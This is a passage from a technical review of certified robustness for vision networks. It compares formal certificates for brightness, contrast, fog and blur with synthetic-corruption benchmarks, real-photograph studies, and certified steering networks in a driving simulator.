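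Empirical tests have covered more kinds of change than proofs have. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang applied 24 changes, including snow, clouds and fog, to ImageNet photographs. They tried 50 random settings of each change on every image and kept the worst result. Accuracy fell from 68.4% on unchanged photographs to 21.4% on average. Training on randomly changed pictures raised that average to 50.0%.

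### A change in the amount of light

A certified formula matches a change in lighting most closely when all the light in a scene grows or shrinks by the same factor. If the light doubles, the tone curve multiplies each pixel value by 2^(1/2.2), or about 1.37. A pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.27, while a value of 0.8 would become 1.10 and is clipped to 1. This is exactly the contrast formula of Mohapatra and colleagues with a factor of 1.37, including the clipping.

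The same conversion turns certified contrast ranges into ranges of physical light. A certificate for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 covers light levels from 33% to 210% of the original, as long as the tone curve is the simple one and the original picture has no clipped pixels.

Clipping causes a further problem for smoothing. If a pixel of 0.8 is brightened by 0.4 and clipped, it becomes 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Clipped changes therefore do not combine into a single change as the theorem requires, so the theorem applies only to the formula without clipping. The guarantee covers a picture in which the brightened pixel is 1.2, which no ordinary image file can store, but not the picture a camera would take. Korzh and colleagues mention an earlier smoothing study of contrast and gamma that does account for storage in 256 levels.

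The brightness formula adds the same number to every pixel, which does not correspond to any simple change in lighting. Turning up a lamp multiplies the light by the same factor on every surface lit only by that lamp. Adding 0.1 to a pixel takes 2.4 times as much light if the pixel starts at 0.2, but only 1.3 times as much if it starts at 0.8.

Gamma has a clearer meaning because it describes a difference between cameras. If one camera uses the exponent 1/2.2 and another uses 1/1.8, the second camera's pixel values are the first camera's values raised to the power 1.22. A certificate for gamma from 1 to 2 covers this change, but it doesn't cover a switch from the first camera to one with no tone curve, which requires a power of 2.2.

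Automatic exposure compensates for much of a change in the light. If the light falls to a sixteenth of its previous level, the camera may amplify the signal sixteen times, which keeps the picture about as bright as before but with four times the relative noise. It may instead expose for sixteen times as long, which makes motion blur sixteen times as long. A certificate for brightness does not cover the extra noise or blur that results from the darker scene.

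### Shadows

A shadow darkens only part of a scene. If a shadow darkens only the second pixel of the earlier three-pixel image (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), from 0.8 to 0.2, the margin m = 2x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁ − 1 becomes 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the answer changes to B.

No values of α and β produce this picture, however wide their ranges. The second and third pixels start out equal, and αx + β always gives equal results for equal pixels. The same holds for gamma, clipping and any other formula that treats all pixels alike.

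This shadow is very dark, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 on the tone curve means that only 5% of the light remains. The answer changes once the second pixel drops below 0.3, which corresponds to about 12% of the light. A milder shadow that lets through a sixth of the light leaves the pixel at 0.35 and the margin at 0.11, so the answer is still A.

A different formula could cover the shadow by replacing x₂ with x₂(1 − s), where s is the shadow's strength. The margin is then 1 − 1.6s, which is positive for any s below 0.625, so this certificate is easy to compute. The shadow's outline is harder to handle. A tree or a passing truck can cast a shadow of any shape, and each shape needs its own proof unless the formula also has parameters for the outline. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every position and size for a square patch that covers part of the image. On their CIFAR-10 networks, patches up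 to about 3 pixels wide on average were safe. Such a patch is a poor model of a shadow because it hides whatever is behind it, but the result shows that local changes can be certified when their shape is simple.

### Fog

Fog depends on distance. The standard formula for the light that reaches the camera from one point of the scene is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−kd).

Here J is the light that would arrive on a clear day, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, k is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. With k = 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light gets through from 10 metres away and 8% from 50 metres. An object's contrast with the fog falls to 2% at 78 metres, so this is dense fog.

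Two objects have the same pixel value on a clear day, J = 0.2, but one is 10 metres from the camera and the other is 50 metres away. Fog of brightness A = 0.8 raises the near object's value to 0.44 and the far one's to 0.75. A global formula gives equal inputs equal outputs, so it cannot produce both values.

If everything in view is 10 metres away, the fog formula reduces to a contrast change with a factor of 0.61 and a fixed shift. But the formula applies to light before the camera applies its tone curve. Suppose that the fog alone would produce a pixel value of 0.9. Pixels that were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a clear day become 0.60, 0.69 and 0.84. The straight line through the first and last of these has a contrast factor of 0.40 and a shift of 0.52, which is outside the ranges that Korzh and colleagues certified. It also puts the middle pixel at 0.72 instead of 0.69.

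A certificate for fog could use the formula directly if each photograph came with a depth map, which gives the distance of every pixel. The density k would then be the only parameter, and the tools that enclose a pixel's curve under rotation could also enclose its curve under fog. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not provide depth maps. The formula also leaves out uneven fog and the glow around headlights.

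### Blur and noise from a real camera

Motion blur depends on distance in the same way as parallax, because the camera moves while it collects light. A car at 72 km/h moves 10 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure. For a camera facing sideways, the shifts in the earlier parallax example become smears 16 pixels long at 5 metres and 1.6 pixels long at 50 metres. Gaussian blur, by contrast, spreads every part of the picture by the same amount in all directions.

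Blur from poor focus also varies across the scene, because objects at the focus distance are sharp and others are not. A certificate for uniform blur is therefore most useful for a flat scene or a small crop around one object.

Sensor noise varies with the brightness of each pixel, and the camera's noise reduction spreads it to neighbouring pixels. A per-pixel limit ε can cover this noise if it is large enough. In a mid-grey image with 4% photon noise, the typical deviation in pixel values after the tone curve is 0.009. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and on average one of them will deviate by more than 0.04, or about ten of the 256 levels. A certificate with ε = 0.04 covers every pattern of changes up to that size, including patterns an attacker would choose but random noise would almost never produce. For ordinary noise, an engineer can photograph the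 same scene many times and count the model's errors.

The usual JPEG compression method divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the numbers that describe each block, so a slight change in the picture can make the result jump. But a program offers only a limited number of quality settings, so a computer can check every one for a given image. It has to check them all again if the picture changes slightly before compression.

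### Photographs taken under controlled light

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES, a collection of 202,000 photographs, to test how classifiers respond to changes in real light and camera settings. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 pictures from TinyImageNet on a large screen and photographed each with the ceiling lamps on and off. For each of the 1,000 test pictures, they used 27 combinations of ISO, exposure time and aperture, plus five shots with automatic exposure.

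The objects in these photographs are pictures on a screen. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen gives off its own light and that this setup misses the way light falls on solid objects. These are the shares of test photographs that four models classified correctly:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
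| ResNet-50, more data and heavy augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Baek and colleagues chose the best setting after seeing the results, so the last column shows what is possible rather than what a camera would achieve. The camera settings mattered much more than the lamps. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of photographs correctly at its best settings and 4.5% at its worst.

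The recorded signal is about 160,000 times as strong at the brightest of the 27 camera settings as at the darkest. A single step in ISO is a factor of eight, which multiplies pixel values by about 2.6 before clipping. The certified contrast ranges end at 1.4, or at 2 when contrast is combined with gamma, so they don't cover most pairs of neighbouring settings.

Baek and colleagues also tested augmentation, which means training on pictures that software has altered. They trained ResNet-50 further in several ways and compared its accuracy on ImageNet-C, a collection of software-corrupted photographs, with its accuracy on ImageNet-ES:

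| Extra training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with heavy augmentation | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops and flips, half of the pictures from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Everything together | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Heavy augmentation raised accuracy by almost 6 points on the software corruptions but lowered it by 1.3 points on the photographs. Training on photographs from the studio raised accuracy on such photographs by about 6 points, although part of this gain may come from learning the quirks of one camera and one screen.

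The 1.3-point drop is small, and the first table shows the opposite pattern, where the ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation and more data beat the plain one by 21 points under automatic exposure. That comparison cannot separate the effect of augmentation from that of the extra data, but ImageNet-ES is still not enough to conclude that training on software-made changes is useless against real ones.

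### A second collection and a check on it

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with printed pictures, which reflect the light in the room, and used six lighting arrangements instead of two. Their collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures. With automatic exposure, 12 models averaged 34.2% accuracy on it, compared with 59.8% on the earlier collection and 90.7% on the original pictures. The group also proposed Lens, which takes several exposures and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. Lens raised the average on ImageNet-ES Diverse to 59.8%.

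The drop from 90.7% to 34.2% seems to show how badly classifiers cope with real light. However, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, found that much of it may come from how the pictures were printed and framed. They took 20 of the 1,000 pictures, printed them again and photographed them in four ways, each under five strengths of light. These are the average results of the same 12 model configurations with automatic exposure:

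| How the picture was printed and framed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% |

Printing the pictures larger raised accuracy by 27 to 32 points with the same lamp and camera. In the wide view of the small prints, the picture typically occupied only about 310 by 235 pixels of the photograph, and fine detail was lost. The original collection had crops of a similar size but scored far lower, and Yuan and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest, among other possibilities, that the camera set its exposure for the whole frame, including a lot of white around the print, and so made the picture too dark.

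Lens also lost its advantage, scoring slightly below automatic exposure on all four sets. In a small trial with real objects (a dog, two cars and a frog, all miniatures), automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The trial had only 12 combinations of object and light, so the gap is little more than one combination per model. Choosing the best exposure for each case afterwards gave 97.9%, so the scenes were nearly always recognisable at some setting, but automatic exposure often missed it.

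These results matter when comparing certificates with real photographs, because a classifier's failure on a photograph of a print may be due to the print, the crop or the exposure as much as to the light.

### Measuring how close a real change comes

Certificates for global changes may still be useful in mild conditions. A wide range of contrast and brightness changes may include a picture very close to the one a thin cloud produces. If the verifier also allows small differences in each pixel, the certificate can cover the real picture even though the formula does not reproduce it exactly.

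Someone could check this with pairs of photographs. Take x and y with the same camera from the same place, before and after the light changes. Then find the member of the family around x that is closest to y, and measure the largest difference in any pixel:

distance = min over κ in B of ( max over pixels p of |y_p − g_x(κ)_p| ).

If the verifier has proved the answer for every image within ε of at least one member of the family, the proof covers y whenever y's distance to the nearest member is at most ε.

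The three-pixel classifier, for example, has a smallest margin of 0.5 over the certified range. Changing each pixel by up to ε lowers the margin by at most 5ε, so the answer cannot change for any ε below 0.1. This table compares four possible second photographs with that limit. In the fog example, the second pixel is 50 metres away and the others are 10 metres away.

| What changed | Second photograph | Distance | Covered | Actual margin |
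|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight differences between exposures | (0.25, 0.79, 0.82) | 0.015 | Yes | 0.90 |
| Twice the light | (0.27, 1, 1) | 0.033 | Yes | 1.45 |
| Deep shadow on the second pixel | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | No | −0.20 |
| Dense fog | (0.60, 0.89, 0.84) | 0.28 | No | 0.42 |

Doubling the light requires a contrast factor of 1.21 and a small shift to match these three pixels exactly. The certified range stops at 1.1, but the small allowance per pixel covers the difference. The allowance cannot cover the shadow or the fog. The classifier is still right in the fog, but the certificate does not cover that case.

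For two real photographs x and y, plotting each pixel's value in y against its value in x is an easy way to check whether one global change in contrast and brightness explains the difference. If it does, the points lie close to a straight line with slope α and intercept β. A shadow splits the points into two bands, and fog spreads them into a band for each distance. Theau and Ducoffe gave no source for the contrast range they used for clouds and glare. Fitting α to many pairs of runway photographs would provide one.

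The camera has to be on a firm mount, because if it moves by half a pixel between the two photographs in a pair, the pixels along a sharp edge can differ by as much as 0.5. Noise alone can push the largest difference above 0.04, as in the mid-grey example, so it helps to average several exposures before measuring and to test the effect of noise separately.

ImageNet-ES already contains suitable pairs, since the camera stayed still while the settings changed. Many of the changes are too large for a test of mild changes, but in some pairs the changes in ISO and shutter speed nearly cancel out. At the same aperture, ISO 2,000 at 1/60 of a second and ISO 16,000 at 1/1,000 differ by a factor of only 2.1 in recorded signal, or about 1.4 in pixel values. Their noise differs much more, so comparing such pairs would show how much of a real difference remains after the best global correction.

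A set of pairs can also support a claim about pictures not yet taken. If 300 pairs are drawn at random from the conditions in which the camera will work, and all of them are within the certified distance, then at 95% confidence at least 99% of all such pairs are within it too. Drawing the pairs at random is harder than measuring them, because rare conditions, such as a low sun over a wet road, may not occur while someone is collecting the photographs.

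## Whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to real ones

Photographing a scene before and after the weather changes takes far more work than editing an existing photograph. Most robustness tests therefore use synthetic corruptions, software imitations of blur, noise, weather or changes in lighting. The best-known set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. If networks that do well on these images also do well in real fog or at night, developers can skip much of the photography, and a certificate for a synthetic corruption would look more relevant to a real camera.

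### Three ways to score a network

Researchers test this by running many networks on images with synthetic changes and images with real ones, then calculating Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, between the two sets of scores. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains, so an r of 0.5 means the fit explains 25%.

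The answer depends on how robustness is measured. If it is measured by plain accuracy, a generally better network tends to score higher on every test, so scores on two tests can correlate even when the tests have little else in common. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the harder test, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

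Some researchers use this loss as the score. Taori and colleagues go further and ask how much better a network does than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on ordinary test photographs and acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder ones. The function β gives the typical harder-test accuracy for a network with that ordinary accuracy, and it comes from a line fitted to networks without special robustness training. The quantity ρ is called effective robustness. If networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 70% on the harder test, the first network above has an effective robustness of 5 points.

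### The dispute of 2020 and 2021

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, comparing synthetic changes with seven "natural" tests made of unaltered pictures. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Two tests use single video frames, and two more score a network on its worst answer among up to 20 neighbouring frames, which penalises inconsistent answers. ImageNet-A contains photographs that one particular network had misclassified.

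This table gives the correlation between effective robustness on some synthetic changes and on four of the natural tests:

| Synthetic change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frame | Worst neighbouring frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
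| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

No synthetic change correlated highly with all seven natural tests. Brightness was among the better predictors, but its correlation of r = 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation. The correlation also depends on the software used to make the change. The table uses the published image files, and when Taori and colleagues applied their own version of the brightness change in memory, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. They also found that training on brightened pictures gave no significant effective robustness on new photographs, so the correlation does not mean that robustness to synthetic changes produces robustness to real ones.

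The negative values for fog and contrast probably come from networks trained to withstand worst-case pixel changes. On the ImageNet videos, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for neighbouring frames, but they do badly when contrast drops. Developers often use this kind of training to make networks easier to certify, as in the earlier experiment with shifted digits. This training can therefore improve a network's certified accuracy and its steadiness from frame to frame while making the network less accurate in fog.

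The natural tests are also limited because none of the seven isolates rain, darkness or a change of exposure. ImageNetV2, for example, contains new photographs of the same kinds of things. A network could be very robust to changes in weather without scoring better on any of these tests.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested this for blur in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry", and compared ten networks' errors on them with the same networks' errors on four synthetic blurs. Some of the networks had extra training on pictures altered by methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix mixes simple changes such as shifts and reduced colour depth. DeepAugment passes pictures through a second network whose internal computations are deliberately disturbed.

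| Network | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| With ten times more training data | 59% | 54.8% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With both | 45% | 51.7% |
| Trained against worst-case pixel changes | 74% | 71.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness" because the networks ranked similarly on the two tests. They give no correlation coefficient, but the ten pairs of figures they list give r = 0.87. The ranking is less certain than it looks, because four of the ten networks fall between 54.2% and 54.8% on real blur, and differences that small could be due to chance in a set of 1,000 photographs.

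Training with both methods cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 points on real blur. A developer who relied on the synthetic result would have chosen the right network but overestimated how much it would reduce the error in service.

The two groups tested some of the same networks, so their results can be put side by side. These are the accuracies of an ordinary ResNet-50 and of the version with both kinds of extra training:

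| Test | ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Software corruptions, average | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Real blurry photographs | 41.3% | 48.3% |
| Paintings, toys and other artistic versions | 36.1% | 46.8% |

On ImageNetV2 the same training raised effective robustness by only 0.7 points, from −0.8 to −0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the methods on clothing photographs that differed from the training pictures in garment size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment was covered. An ordinary ResNet-50's score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 out of 100, and no method did much to close the gap. These results give some support to both groups, since training on altered pictures helped against real blur and unfamiliar textures but hardly at all against a new collection of photographs or a change of viewpoint.

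In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a different choice of synthetic changes would better predict robustness to real ones. They measured how far training on each of 40 corruptions protects a network against the others, then grouped the corruptions that protect against each other into six categories, including spatial changes, blurs and changes of lighting.

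Across 21 networks, robustness to one corruption correlated with robustness to another at 0.67 on average when both came from the same category, but at only 0.10 when they came from different categories. Rotation and brightness belong to different categories. If robustness to synthetic rotation hardly predicts robustness to synthetic changes in lighting, then certified robustness to rotation is a poor predictor of robustness to real changes in lighting.

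Laugros and colleagues built thousands of random selections of corruptions from their categories and correlated each with five natural tests. The average correlation was 0.668 for selections of six corruptions from only two categories, 0.716 for one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.748 for three from each. It was 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for its companion ImageNet-P, which tests whether answers change between slightly different pictures.

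The ranking was reversed on ImageNetV2, where both older collections did better than the new selections. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why. Their correlations are also much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, partly because they score a network by its loss of accuracy. They checked that the networks had comparable ordinary accuracies, but this controls for accuracy less strictly than subtracting the expected score.

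### Driving scenes in real weather

All three studies used classifiers, and their natural tests provided little evidence about weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions a vehicle's camera faces. It tested semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

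They applied the 15 standard synthetic corruptions to Cityscapes images at strength 3 of 5, because earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong. For real changes, they used ACDC, a set of street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, in places similar to those in Cityscapes. The score was mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area the two cover, then averages over classes.

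The last column of this table is the square of r, the share of the variation in the real score that the synthetic score accounts for:

| Synthetic change | Real condition | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Networks' average scores over the 15 synthetic corruptions correlate well with their scores on ACDC, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can substitute for real ones for comparing networks. The networks' worst scores over the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with ACDC than their averages did.

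The individual results vary much more. Robustness to synthetic and real changes agrees best for snow, although synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person. Synthetic frost predicts robustness to real fog better than synthetic fog does, even though it is only a partly transparent picture of frost laid over the photograph. This suggests that a convincing name or appearance is a poor reason to trust a synthetic change.

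Synthetic brightness changes agree least with their real counterpart, and they are among the changes that researchers certify most often. This is partly because the usual software for this corruption makes pictures brighter, and brightening a daytime street is an odd way to imitate night. A darkening formula might have done better, though it would still lack the noise, motion blur and street lamps of a real night. The figure of 0.270 is therefore evidence against one way of imitating night, and researchers would need to test darkening directly before applying the figure to every brightness formula.

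A low r can also occur because a mild corruption leaves all the networks with almost the same score, so there is little variation to correlate with anything, however realistic the corruption is. The high values may be inflated, because the scores in this study are not adjusted for each network's performance on clear days. Among the 78 ordinary classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, accuracy on plain ImageNet photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, without any corruptions. Some of the 0.759 may likewise reflect that certain networks segment better in every kind of weather.

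### Synthetic changes that use the scene's depth

One response to such mismatches is to make the software follow the physics more closely. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 changes, most of which use each pixel's distance from the camera or a full 3D model of the scene. Their fog and motion blur vary with distance, as in the earlier examples. With a scene model, they can also add shadows from a lamp outside the frame, or move the camera until a plant hides part of a refrigerator.

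To compare these changes with the older flat corruptions, Kar and colleagues adjusted the strengths until both kinds altered the pictures by the same average amount, according to a standard measure of similarity. They applied 14 of the changes at five strengths to 16,000 indoor pictures, producing about a million images. The main tasks were estimating the distance of each point and the direction each surface faces. They report that performance fell drastically for the networks, which included several with the kinds of robustness training described above.

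Kar and colleagues also report that errors on these pictures agree well with errors on photorealistic renderings, which take much longer to produce. That supports using the method as a faster substitute for rendering. But the renderings are themselves computer-made, so the comparison cannot show how well the networks would perform in real fog.

Each changed image is also partly guesswork. The program has to invent any surfaces that the simulated camera movement uncovers. For datasets without depth measurements, such as ImageNet, another network estimates the depth, and its errors carry over into the simulated fog or blur.

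### Networks built for certification

The networks discussed so far were mostly trained for accuracy or general robustness, but Li and colleagues tested networks they had built for certification. They report that their models, trained and smoothed for changes such as rotation and blur, are also much more robust on ImageNet-C and on CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent set for small pictures. This is encouraging because the certificates do not cover most of these corruptions. But both sets are synthetic, so the robustness carried over only from one group of software changes to another. The gain may also come from the training, which exposes the network to many altered pictures whether or not anyone later computes a certificate.

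Some of the networks that Taori and colleagues tested come from work on certificates against pixel noise. Four are ResNet-50 networks trained with different amounts of random pixel noise. The "attack" column gives the average accuracy under four kinds of small worst-case pixel change.

| Noise in training | Ordinary photographs | Software corruptions | Attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
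|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 41.8% | 21.3% | 0.31 points |
| 0.25 | 70.3% | 40.7% | 63.9% | 0.28 points |
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 39.8% | 61.4% | 0.04 points |
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 34.9% | 52.1% | 0.12 points |

Training with noise of 0.25 tripled accuracy under attack, the kind of change these networks' certificates cover. It did not improve accuracy on software corruptions or new photographs, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 5 points. Rotation or contrast certificates might behave differently, since they involve different training. Still, the table shows that a network can improve greatly on the changes it was prepared for while its results on other changes stay flat or get worse.

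### Why a correlation does not carry a guarantee over

If certified accuracy for contrast changes correlated highly with accuracy in real fog, a developer could choose the network with the highest certified accuracy and expect it to be among the better ones in fog. The developer would still have no guarantee for any particular picture taken in fog.

A correlation compares many networks by their average scores, while a certificate applies to one network and one starting image. Real fog usually produces an image outside the certified set, where the proof does not constrain the network's prediction.

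Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 photographs, 60 of which have a certificate for contrast changes, and misclassifies 20 of the same scenes in fog. All 20 errors could be among the 40 photographs without a certificate, in which case the network misclassifies half of those scenes and none of the certified ones. The errors could also all be among the certified photographs, and the network would then misclassify a third of those scenes. Certified accuracy and accuracy in fog are the same in both cases, so a study that compares only these two numbers across networks cannot distinguish them.

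Even a perfect correlation between certified and real-world accuracy does not determine how accurate the networks are in real conditions. If every network's accuracy in fog were exactly 40 percentage points below its certified accuracy, r would be 1. If the best of these networks had 90% certified accuracy, it would still misclassify half the foggy pictures.

A low correlation, on the other hand, does not weaken a certificate for the pictures it covers.

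Average accuracy also hides poor performance in rare conditions. If a camera is in fog 1% of the time, and its network is right 98% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in fog, its overall accuracy is 97.4%. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, base their definition of robustness on this problem. They treat a corrupted picture as an unlikely result of the same process that produces ordinary pictures, in which the surroundings, the sensor and the later processing each vary. A robustness test should then deliberately make unlikely conditions common, for example by testing every type of road sign in snow.

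They separate this from a true change in the process, such as moving to a country with different signs. The distinction helps in interpreting the dispute of 2020 and 2021. Blur and snow are rare events that a camera in one place will eventually record, whereas ImageNetV2 and the clothing pictures mainly test whether a network works on a different collection of images. Certificates for image transformations target the first problem, so weak results on the second are less informative about them.

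### A test that could connect the two

Testing whether certificates are useful beyond the sets of images they cover requires looking at individual images, using pairs of before-and-after photographs like those described earlier. For each pair in which the network classifies the first photograph correctly, the tester tries to certify that photograph, then runs the network on the second and records whether it fails. This gives two failure rates, one for scenes with a certificate and one for scenes without.

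If the certified scenes fail less often, the certificate carries some information about the real change, but that alone would not show that the proof is worth computing. A photograph with a large margin is easier to certify, and a change of light is probably also less likely to make the network misclassify it. The tester would therefore have to compare certified and uncertified scenes with similar margins. If the difference in failure rates disappears, the margin is just as good a warning sign, and any network provides it without extra computation.

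The test needs about 430 scenes in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference). Comparing scenes with similar margins would take more. The 1,000 test pictures of ImageNet-ES are about enough for a first attempt, with a lamps-on photograph as the starting image and a lamps-off one as the real change. For a smoothed classifier, the tester would also have to run the full vote on both photographs.

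The studies by Taori, Hendrycks, Laugros, Agnihotri and their colleagues do not allow this comparison, because they score networks without computing certificates for the images. The robot-arm experiment described earlier did not include certificates either. Li and colleagues have both certified models and results on corrupted pictures, so repeating their evaluation with the images sorted by certificate would take little extra work. This first step would show whether certified images are less likely to be misclassified under other synthetic changes. The test could then be repeated with pairs of real photographs instead of corrupted pictures.

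## Certificates over rendered and learned image changes

A developer who can photograph or simulate a condition such as fog can certify a network against it without a formula for the condition. The verifier needs a set of images described by a few numbers, and pictures of the condition can be used to build that set. The simplest way is to take one picture in clear weather and another in fog from the same position, then certify the network over every mixture of the two. A more ambitious way is to train a second network to generate changed images, then certify the original network over everything the second can generate.

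### Blending two renders

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, certified small networks that steer a car from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each chosen position on a road, the simulator draws the view once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. Because the camera does not move between the two pictures, they differ only in the condition. The certified images are

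x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_degraded − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

The image is the clear picture at s = 0 and the degraded one at s = 1. A pixel that is 0.3 in clear weather and 0.7 in fog has the value 0.5 at s = 0.5. Because each pixel changes linearly with s, the verifier can represent the images exactly, without the enclosing lines that DeepG needs for rotation. All the looseness in the bounds comes from the network's layers. To reduce it, Ghalan and colleagues divide the range of s into 16 parts and use CROWN to bound the steering angle in each. With only four parts, one bound was 1.07 times the limit they wanted to prove.

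They had first tried the standard fog formula, with fog density as its only parameter. It explained about 85% of the variation in pixel values in the road area of CARLA's foggy pictures (R² = 0.848), but the errors were still large, typically 39% of the standard deviation of those values. They abandoned the formula because the network's steering changed far more under it than under the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

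They also considered real photographs from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in bad weather. Its clear and degraded pictures of a place come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene change along with the weather. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed pictures cannot represent.

### A limit on the steering error

A change of steering angle matters only if it takes the car out of its lane, so Ghalan and colleagues worked out how much error the car can absorb. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 66.8 centimetres on each side. The car drives at a constant v = 8.94 metres per second (32 km/h) and has a wheelbase of L = 3.005 metres. If the steering is wrong by a small constant angle Δδ for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by

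y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With y = 0.668 and T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit is 0.0120 in its units.

Every number in this calculation except T comes from the road and the car. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose T based on the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on a simulated highway. They used the same value on a second road, a city arterial with tighter corners.

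At each position, they subtract the steering angle for the clear picture from the angle for the blended one, then average these differences over the lap. A network passes if the average stays within the limit of ±0.0120 for every combination of strengths, including those that vary between positions. They first tested the worst single position, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

The lap of the arterial has 133 positions. The average is a sum with a separate term for each position, so its worst value can be found by finding the worst strength at each position independently. Testing ten strengths at each position takes 1,330 runs of the network and finds the worst of all 10¹³³ combinations. Ghalan and colleagues point out that nobody could drive that many combinations, but this comparison overstates the proof's advantage over testing. The proof's advantage is that it also covers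 the strengths between the ten tested.

### What the proofs predicted

For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network in clear weather only and another in all four conditions. The networks are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each network drove three laps in each condition, and the verifier analysed the same conditions without any driving. The table gives the greatest distance between the car's centre and the centre of the lane.

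| Road | Training | Condition | Farthest from lane centre | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 40 cm | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 11 cm | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | 26 cm | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 16 cm | Yes |
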